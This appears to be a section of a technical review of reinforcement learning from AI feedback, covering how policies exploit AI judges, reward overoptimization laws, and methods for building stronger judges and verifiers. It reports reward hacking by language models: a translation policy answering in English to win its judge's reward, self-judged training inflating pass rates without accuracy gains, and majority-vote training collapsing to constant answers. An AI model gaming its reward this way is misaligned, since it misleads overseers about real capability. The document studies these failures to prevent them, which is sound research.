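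A judge that scores one translation at a time gives many of them the maximum score. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum to between 28 and 64 percent of translations when it scored them singly, and to between 22 and 40 percent when it scored a group together. For DeepSeek-R1, the ranges were 19 to 47 percent when scoring singly and 3 to 13 percent when scoring a group. Joint scoring also raised Gemini's average accuracy at ranking translations from 56 to 70 percent. Part of that improvement comes from avoiding ties, because the accuracy measure counts a tie as a mistake whenever one translation is better.

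Yang and colleagues then trained one judge for each format and used each to train a policy. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B, but the judges were separate from the policies and had learned from Gemini's annotations. The reward approached its ceiling early in training with single scoring, but rose gradually and kept fluctuating with joint scoring. Joint scores are relative to the group, so they are less likely to all rise toward the maximum, and part of the difference between the two reward curves comes from the scoring format itself.

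The policies themselves differed much more. In this table, a separate 120-billion-parameter model graded the translations with a human reference at hand:

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Single scoring | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Joint scoring | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

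The policy trained on single scores had started answering in English regardless of the language requested, and its judge rewarded it for doing so. The early plateau was therefore exploitation, although testing only translation into English would have shown an improvement. Single scoring can't be the whole cause, because two established translation metrics also score one translation at a time, and policies trained on them reached 75 and 82 in the last column.

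### A check that the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured exploitation in models that judge themselves. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K, and a program checked their final answers against the answer key. The results were never used in prompts or training. The model being trained had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept accuracy artificially low. The 4-billion-parameter model got only 21 percent of the questions right.

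In each of two rounds, the policy answered 128 training questions four times. The same model scored every answer without seeing the answer key, and DPO then trained the policy to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. In runs of five rounds, the share accepted stayed near 90 percent and accuracy remained flat.

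At the start, the judge accepted 96 percent of right answers and 65 percent of wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21 to 28 percent. But 72 percent of the accepted answers and 97 percent of the rejected ones were wrong. If these rates also held for the training pairs, about 70 percent of the pairs compared two wrong answers. Training on such a pair can teach the policy only which wrong answers the judge accepts.

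As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and kept everything else the same. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed during this training, so the judge's errors must have caused the inflation. However, accuracy rose by only 3 points, so the policy had little to learn in this format even from perfect verdicts. This makes the flat accuracy in the run trained on the judge's verdicts less surprising.

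The new errors also convinced judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run. Over three runs, the panel in the last row accepted an average of 65 percent of wrong answers after training. Larger Qwen judges accepted somewhat fewer, but the 14-billion-parameter one still accepted three quarters. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose when the panel was used as the training reward, from 41 to 73 percent for the panel itself and from 56 to 85 percent for a 14-billion-parameter judge outside it.

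Zhou explains this by arguing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, then so is any panel that combines their votes in a sensible way, and no such panel can reject the most plausible wrong answers. The judges' mistakes were positively correlated, which fits this explanation. The panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if the judges had erred independently.

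### What the error bound can predict

The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can be at most 1 minus accuracy, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, but when both quantities describe the same model it is plain arithmetic and no experiment could contradict it. The exact expression is more informative:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)F - aM,$$

where *a* is accuracy, *F* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *M* is the share of right answers it rejects. The gap reaches its limit only if the judge accepts everything.

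Under the bound, an accurate policy can't have a large gap. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it was right 84 percent of the time, which limits the gap to 16 points, and the observed gap was 9 points. A less accurate policy can have a larger gap, but whether it does depends on *F* and on chance. Zhou ran Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge five times. Accuracy stayed near 24 percent in every run, so the same bound applied to all five. The pass rate rose from about 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent in three runs and didn't rise significantly in the other two.

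Nor does a larger model escape the problem. These are averages for Qwen3 models judging themselves, on a sample of 128 questions:

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 |
| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 |
| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 |

The gap is smallest for the largest model, but only because that model makes fewer errors. The smallest model's gap is 76 percent of the maximum its accuracy allows, and the other models' gaps are between 87 and 93 percent of theirs. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest before training, when it accepted 44 percent of wrong answers, but after training the original judge accepted 93 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. A larger model is safer on a fixed set of questions because it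 gets more of them right, but harder questions would give it as much room for error as a smaller model has.

### Making the judge answer first

As a remedy, Zhou tested having the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the problem, it accepted 72 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 1.2 percent when it had to state its own answer first. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of right answers.

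A judge that solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7 percent here. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer had anchored the judge, even though it could have solved most of the problems itself.

Anchoring may not be the only reason, since some of the improvement could come from giving the judge room to work the problem out. The ordinary judge had to reply with a score and a short explanation within 256 tokens, which left little room for arithmetic. In the Gemma experiment, the independent solver had its reasoning mode switched on and up to 2,048 tokens.

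Using the independent verdict as the training reward prevented the inflation. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match and a judge that can solve the task.

Size helps with the second requirement. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let judges choose among them. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model itself chose, the gap between the pass rate and the share of chosen programs that worked was 59 points. Making this judge commit to its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

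The mathematics experiment also gave the judge an advantage that a self-judging model normally lacks. The judge and the policy had the same weights, but only the judge could reason. If both can reason, the independent verdict only rewards the policy for agreeing with another of the model's own answers.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used agreement of this kind as the only reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times. Answers that matched the most common result earned 1 and the rest earned 0. The current model supplied the votes at every step, so the judge changed along with the policy.

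Early on, this worked about as well as training on the answer key. Peak accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data was roughly double the starting accuracy. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training with the key. With the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 percent of what the key eventually achieved. It then fell sharply, while accuracy from training with the key kept rising slowly.

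As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each question agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

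Sharpening alone doesn't explain this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward also sharpens a model towards its most common answer to each prompt. That would lower accuracy only where that answer is wrong, and 0 was probably not the model's most common answer to either science question when training began.

This exploit works because the judge changes as the model trains. When the current model supplies the votes, answering 0 to everything earns the full reward on every question as soon as the attempts agree. If a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the votes, the same strategy would earn a reward only on the few questions where 0 was already the most common answer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every question is an optimal policy under their reward, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics.

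Starting accuracy probably affects both failures. It determines how often the majority is right and may also affect when collapse begins. At 16 problems per step, the DAPO run peaked within roughly the first half of its first pass through the data. On MATH, which is easier, collapse came only after more than two passes, or 1,500 steps. On hard problems, a model has fewer correct majorities to reinforce, which may make it more likely to adopt the constant answer. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

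These experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they give no direct evidence about the effect of model size. A larger model's majority answers would presumably be correct more often at the start, and it could gain more before any collapse. It could still collapse, because giving the same answer every time earns the full reward at any model size.

Instead of votes, other methods reward the model's confidence or the low entropy of its output. These rewards have the same loophole, because a model can be just as confident in a constant answer as in a correct one. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods like these often collapse after early gains. It proposes drawing the reward from other versions of the same question and from a source separate from the current policy, such as a slowly updated copy of the model. This made training more stable, but collapse remains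 possible because a constant answer would still earn the full reward once the slower copy had adopted it.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that safeguards of this kind reduce the model's tendency to confirm its own mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. The simplest remedy Shafayat and colleagues suggest is to stop training at the peak, using a small set of problems with known answers to find it. The sudden jump in the reward could also serve as a warning when there are no labels.

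It remains unclear when training without labels works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), which notes that some reported gains may come from contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

People often suspect a judge of preferring text that it wrote itself. To test this, one has to separate three things: how lenient the judge is, how convincing the writer's mistakes are, and whether the judge treats its own mistakes more kindly than other judges do. Results from Zhou allow a rough version of the test, because Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B each judged wrong answers from both models before any self-judged training:

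| Judge | Wrong answers by Qwen3-4B | Wrong answers by Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% accepted | 35% accepted |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% accepted | 54% accepted |

Gemma is the more lenient judge, and both judges accept Qwen's mistakes more often than Gemma's. After adjusting for both effects, the models favour their own answers by about 4 points on average. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the Gemma column is based on roughly 200 wrong answers and the two columns used different samples of questions.

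It is unclear whether self-preference grows with capability. Before training, the four Qwen3 models accepted 67, 65, 44 and 61 percent of their own wrong answers, from smallest to largest, with no clear trend. These rates also depend on how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. A proper test would need models of every size to judge one another's answers.

Self-preference may matter less when a model judges its own responses than when it compares different models. If every response comes from the judge itself, a uniform bonus for its own text raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The bonus would distort a comparison between the judge and other models, and it could distort training that compares a model's own answers with another model's.

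The model trained on its own verdicts seems to have learned to exploit both weaknesses that judges share across families and weaknesses specific to one family. In the earlier table of five judges, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 20 to 26 points among the Qwen judges, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. But Gemma already accepted most of the wrong answers, so its rate had less room to rise. Choosing a judge from another family may therefore help, but how much depends on the family.

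### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues also measured the rise and fall of true quality as a curve, using GPT-3 models that are now obsolete. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human annotators, and its "gold" score counted as true quality. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model and recorded the policy's gold score.

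Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in gold score closely followed one formula for best-of-*n* selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

α describes the initial climb, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors come to dominate. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-*n* formula, chosen on data with up to 1,000 responses per question, later predicted results for up to 60,000.

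Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-*n*, it comes at *d* = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, it comes at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and has a height of β times that distance. These are some invented values:

| Method | α | β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-*n* | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
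| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 |

In the first row, the peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among more lowers quality, which returns to its starting level at 25 nats. Halving β doubles the gain and moves the peak to about 200 billion responses, more than anyone would sample. In this example, best-of-*n* selection with the better reward model would in practice never reach the point where quality starts to fall.

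Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so larger reward models helped almost entirely because they took longer to exploit. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models were barely better than chance.

The size of the policy mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between predicted and actual reward. This suggests that the larger policy didn't find the reward model's errors any sooner. However, two sizes can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

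A KL penalty didn't improve the best trade-off between gold score and distance in these runs. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and individual questions can depart from them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses. Among 100 responses, the highest-scoring one was about a tornado. Its score from the reward model was nearly four times the sponge's, but its gold score was below zero. Among 30,000 responses, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

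In RLAIF, the judge corresponds to the gold model, because it supplies the labels. These laws therefore describe what happens when a reward model copies the judge imperfectly, and they don't cover errors in the judge's own verdicts. Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes should help with the imperfect copying. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the same distance into *k* stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log *k* to the gold score. In the third row of the table, two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. If the judge accepts convincing wrong answers, however, fresh labels would only make the reward model copy those mistakes more accurately. Zhou's experiments had no reward model between judge and policy, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge.

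*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for response length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse. Smaller policies exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did, so policy size may matter more than the 2022 experiments suggested.

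The 2022 laws gave no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues supply one with their square-root-of-log bound, which also indicates that the KL budget, the limit on how far the policy may move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, while a larger one mostly lets the policy exploit the reward model. Under their formula, the budget should less than double when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. They have not yet tested the rule by training a policy.

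## Stronger judges in experiments and in developers' reports

If a policy stops improving because its judge makes mistakes, a better judge should let it improve further, even if the policy stays the same size. A larger judge is the obvious choice, but a developer whose policy is already its largest model doesn't have one. The alternatives are to use more computation on each verdict, train the judge at judging, or give it information it lacks. Most experiments on these methods measured only judge agreement, so they are weaker evidence about how a better judge would affect a policy.

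### More computation per verdict

A judge uses the least compute when it gives its verdict in one token. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict or a score. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels are themselves AI feedback. Agreement with those labels was 52 percent with one-token verdicts and 68 percent when the model reasoned first and a majority of 32 attempts decided. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, the correlation with true quality rises from 0.07 to 0.53.

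Both tests used the same weights and the same information, so a model judging itself could make the same gain. A one-token verdict can therefore badly understate what a model can judge.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much a judge improves when it evaluates the same responses repeatedly. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, is a version of Google's Gemma-2-27B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to evaluate responses. For each query, it writes a set of principles, criticises the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. A program repeats this *k* times, shuffling the responses, and adds up each response's scores. A sum of 32 scores can take many more values than a single score, so ties are rarer. In another version, a second model (the meta reward model) predicts which critiques led to a correct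 verdict, and the program adds up only the scores from the half it rates highest.

This is the average accuracy on four judge benchmarks:

| | 1 verdict | 8 verdicts | 32 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up all scores | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Adding up the better half | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

The first figure is for a verdict sampled at random. If the model always writes its most likely next token instead, a single verdict reaches 69.9 percent. Compared with that, 32 votes add about one point, and the meta reward model brings the total gain to about three points.

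Votes have diminishing returns because a judge repeats many of its mistakes. Suppose a single score has a correlation of ρ₁ with true quality, and two scores for the same response have a correlation of *r* with each other. The average of *k* scores then has a correlation with true quality of

$$\rho_k = \rho_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}},$$

which can never exceed $\rho_1/\sqrt{r}$. With *r* = 0.8, unlimited votes raise the correlation by 12 percent, and the first eight votes already raise it by 10 percent. The meta reward model can go further because it learned from labels which critiques had been right, and those labels are outside information.

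Liu and colleagues also trained larger judges. On Reward Bench, one of the four benchmarks, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one verdict from a judge with 671 billion parameters. They conclude that adding computation at judging time can be more effective than increasing model size. But the larger judge, built on DeepSeek-V3, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas the smaller one uses all 27 billion. The smaller judge needs less memory, but if the verdicts are equally long, its 32 votes take about 23 times as much computation as the larger judge's single verdict.

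Taking many votes from a small judge does not always make up for its size. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same data. On PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with tests of correctness, using 32 votes raised the smaller judge's accuracy from 59.8 to 61.3 percent, while the larger judge reached 69.6 percent with a single verdict.

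### Training the judge

Training a judge requires pairs of responses in which the better one is known. Whitehouse and colleagues constructed 22,000 such pairs without asking anyone for a preference. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version. That answer can be fluent, but it addresses the wrong question, so it serves as the worse response to the original prompt. Tianlu Wang and colleagues had used this method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), where they fine-tuned a judge on its own written reasoning. The other 5,000 pairs come from MATH, and the worse response in each is a solution that reached a wrong final answer.

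J1 uses reinforcement learning. The judge reasons, gives a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right. These are its results before and after training:

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
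| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 32.3% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |

On RewardBench, the trained 8B judge catches up with the untrained 70B judge, though Whitehouse and colleagues also used this benchmark to choose which version of each judge to keep. On RM-Bench, it does better than the untrained 70B. But when the task is to identify the correct answer, training widened the gap between the 8B and 70B judges, from 11.0 to 13.7 points on PPE's correctness pairs and from 16.3 to 18.0 on JudgeBench. Cao and colleagues had found that fine-tuning removes much of a large judge's advantage. The two results are compatible if training mostly corrects how a small judge weighs the qualities of an answer but can't supply the knowledge it lacks.

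The 70B judge improved by 7.2 points on correctness but by only 0.4 on human preferences. This is not very surprising, because constructed pairs teach a judge to notice a wrong answer or an answer to the wrong question, but contain little information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

The trained judges learned to write their own reference answer and compare the responses with it, much as Zhou made a judge commit to an answer first. Their verdicts still depended on the order of the responses. The 8B judge reversed its verdict on 37 percent of PPE's correctness pairs when the responses swapped places, and on 29 percent if training rewarded it only for being right in both orders. A version that scored each response separately, which removes the effect of order, tied on only 9 percent of pairs. This advantage may not carry over to training, because Yang and colleagues saw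 a policy exploit a judge that scored translations one at a time.

How the judge learns from its own reasoning also matters. Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned their 8B judge on chains of its own reasoning that had led to the labelled answer, and its agreement with the labels stayed at 67 percent. When they used DPO to contrast those chains with ones that had led to a wrong verdict, agreement rose to 74 percent, about the same as for a conventional reward model. Much of this improvement was specific to the source of the labels. Across their experiments, trained judges beat the untrained model by 9 to 31 points on data like the training data and by 2 to 6 points on other data.

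A judge trained in this way starts as the model itself but becomes a different checkpoint, with information from the labels in its weights. The labels seem essential, since *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports no clear improvement in judging when the judge was trained without them.

### Better judges, same policy

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, went on to train policies, so their experiment is useful here despite its narrow design. They divided the judge's work between two models. A generative model from the OPT family writes two explanations of a response, one assuming it is correct and one assuming it isn't. A masked language model, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, then reads the prompt, the response and one explanation, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the response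 is correct by filling in a blank. The reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes", one for each explanation.

The masked models, BERT-large and DeBERTa-large, are old designs with fewer than half a billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won against its starting point, with GPT-4o deciding and ties left out:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
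|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2% | 71.1% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with explanations | 59.6% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 53.1% | 69.3% | 88.5% |
| DeBERTa-large with explanations | 61.0% | 79.7% | 93.6% |

Explanations helped both judges. It is less clear whether the masked model is the better judge, because each figure comes from eight rounds of 100 comparisons, many of them ties. Even if the rounds were independent, the standard error for the dialogue tasks would be about two points.

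Ning and colleagues then varied the size of the model that writes the explanations, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The policy's win rate rose at first but soon levelled off, although GPT-4o's ratings of the explanations kept rising. One plausible reason is that the small masked model, which stayed the same throughout, limited the judge because it couldn't make use of finer explanations.

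The paper's explanation is that a judge's comprehension determines how well it rewards. Its evidence is a strong correlation (R² of 0.85 to 0.90) between a model's confidence in a preference and its confidence in a logical inference. But for this test, the researchers defined the preferred label as "entailment", the statement that follows logically from another, so the two confidences measured nearly the same thing and a strong correlation was to be expected.

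### Information from outside the model

When a model has no way of working out an answer, an expert's reference answer can supply it, as Krumdick and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o showed, but computation and practice at judging cannot. The model being trained can still be the judge, with the expert's knowledge of that particular question added.

Reference answers are expensive, but each one can help to judge every response to its question in every round. A human preference label covers only one pair of responses and becomes less useful as the policy changes.

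A rubric can replace the reference for questions with no single right answer, as it did in *Grad2Reward*. The source of the rubric matters, because a model that writes its own criteria adds no outside information. Liu and colleagues tested self-written and filtered principles on a set of difficult chat responses. GPT-4o was right 76.1 percent of the time without principles, 75.9 percent with its own, and 77.8 percent with filtered ones. Gemma-2-27B rose from 59.1 percent without principles to 64.0 percent with its own and 68.0 percent with filtered ones.

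The filter kept the principles under which GPT-4o's scores had matched the correct answer for the same pair. Because it used the test's answer key, no judge could get these results on new questions. The experiment is better read as an estimate of how much good criteria help a judge, though part of the measured gain came from the correct answers used to select them.

Outside information can also be used to check the judge's reasoning. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a method for improving a judge's written critiques. A model lists one to five decisive points that a good critique of two responses should address. A frozen verifier, which doesn't see the judge's final choice, labels how the critique deals with each point, and a program turns the labels into a score. The judge then uses these diagnoses to revise its critique. The model that lists the points sees only the task and the responses, without any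 human critique or preference label, so its points may be wrong in the same way as the judge's critique, particularly if the two models are related.

*Reward Engine* (2026) treats a reward more like software, testing it before use on counterexamples, or cases it gets wrong. A repair has to pass all the cases collected so far, and the reward then stays frozen while in use. Freezing keeps the reward from drifting along with the policy, as happened in Shafayat and colleagues' runs with majority votes, but it can't protect against an exploit that nobody has yet collected as a counterexample. The paper also cites a finding by Stechly and colleagues (2025) that simply asking a model again can account for gains that people credit to critique.

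Tools reduce how much a model has to judge on its own. Chen and colleagues describe systems that run a database query to see whether it works, or pass a plan to a symbolic checker that identifies which step fails. They note that nearly all the recent systems in their survey base a model's critique on feedback of this kind, after earlier work found that models largely can't correct their own reasoning without it. In their account, the field traded some autonomy for reliability.

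A formal proof checker is the strongest judge. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the share of wrong proofs it accepts is practically zero, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. But it isn't a language model, so training on its verdicts is not RLAIF in the strict sense. Someone also has to state the problem in a formal language, and a valid proof of a badly translated statement doesn't solve the original problem. Most of what people ask a language model for can't be stated formally.

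### Kimi K2: a critic updated on checkable tasks

Developers combine these methods when they train large models, and their reports are the best evidence that self-judging is practical at scale. The reports are less useful for measuring how much self-judging contributes, because few compare model sizes or include a run without the self-judge. Chen and colleagues also point out that outsiders see only what developers choose to publish.

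The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Much of the Chinese company's reinforcement learning for the model used tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. On tasks without checkable results, the model judged its own responses. The announcement of Kimi K2 gives writing a research report as an example.

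Moonshot first trained the model as a judge on preference data from public and internal sources. During reinforcement learning, the policy (the "actor") writes several responses to a prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs. It applies three kinds of rubric:

- Core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone.
- Prescriptive rubrics forbid two habits, opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good.
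- Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

The prescriptive rubrics are there to prevent exploitation. Both habits could raise a judge's opinion of a response without making it any more useful.

With *K* responses to a prompt, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

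where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the *K* responses. The loss is zero when a response that scores one point above average has become $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely as before. This is essentially the solution for a KL penalty, with τ in the role of β. But $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy, not the starting model, so τ limits how far the policy moves in one step and doesn't limit the total distance. An error in the critic can therefore accumulate over many steps, as in the repeated rounds of self-rewarding.

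Moonshot protects against this mainly by also using the outcomes of the policy's attempts at tasks with checkable results to update the critic. The critic changes along with the policy, but unlike the judge in a closed loop, it receives new information from answer keys and test suites. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgment of essays and conversations too.

The report doesn't test that step, which is the one that most needs testing. J1 gives some reason for doubt, since training a 70-billion-parameter judge on constructed pairs and mathematics greatly improved its verdicts on correctness but hardly changed its agreement with human preferences. Moonshot's case differs because it also trained its critic on preference data and gave it rubrics. Still, checkable tasks probably help most with the parts of an open-ended response that can be right or wrong.

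The report acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics treat phrases such as "I might be wrong" as faults and reward a single clear answer. In Young's terms, the constitution's direction includes a component for assertiveness, and a model can become too assertive. Updating the critic on mathematics wouldn't remove the preference for assertive answers, because it comes from the rubrics.

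In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. This suggests that self-critique at this scale did no obvious harm. The ranking doesn't show how much self-critique helped, because it also reflects the pretraining, the supervised data and the rest of the training. Moonshot published results for small models with and without a change to its optimiser, but no similar comparison for the self-critique reward.

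### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier that learns from experts

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. These proofs are harder to judge because a program can't check them and a correct conclusion may follow from faulty reasoning. When the model had to write and assess a proof at once, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws, so self-judging without preparation would have been of little use.

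Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A score of 1 meant complete and rigorous, 0.5 meant minor errors, and 0 meant a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the issues it finds in a proof and gives its own score $s'$. The reward for that score is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's score.

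This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a zero gets full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored some of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those scores to check whether the reported flaws exist. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were no less accurate. Some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to exploit the meta-verifier's errors, since the same meta-verifier was used in the reward.

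The proof generator then learns from the verifier. It writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, and receives

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

provided the format is right. Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the quality of its assessment, between 0 and 1. The table shows the highest reward it can get:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
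|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator never gains reward by claiming that a flawed proof is correct, and it gets more reward for repairing the flaw than for admitting it. These incentives depend on the verifier, because if it gives a wrong proof a score of 1, the generator gets the full reward for claiming that the proof is correct.

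The verifier also has to improve as the generator's errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues produced new labels by running the verifier many times on each proof and checking every flaw it reported with several meta-verifications. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, that score became the label. If no run found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. They sent unclear cases to the experts or discarded them. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

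Here repetition does more than average out noise, because a single confirmed flaw can outweigh many analyses that missed it. Suppose each run has a 10 percent chance of detecting a particular flaw. Then 64 independent runs all miss it only about once in 850 cases. If the chance is 1 percent per run, they all miss it 53 percent of the time. If the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all, more runs do not help, and the next verifier is trained on a label that marks the proof as perfect.

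The judge and the policy are closely related throughout. Each generator starts from the verifier's checkpoint, and from the second iteration the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines both abilities. The final model can both generate and verify. The outside information came from the mathematicians' scores, mostly early on, and later iterations used computation to get more out of those scores.

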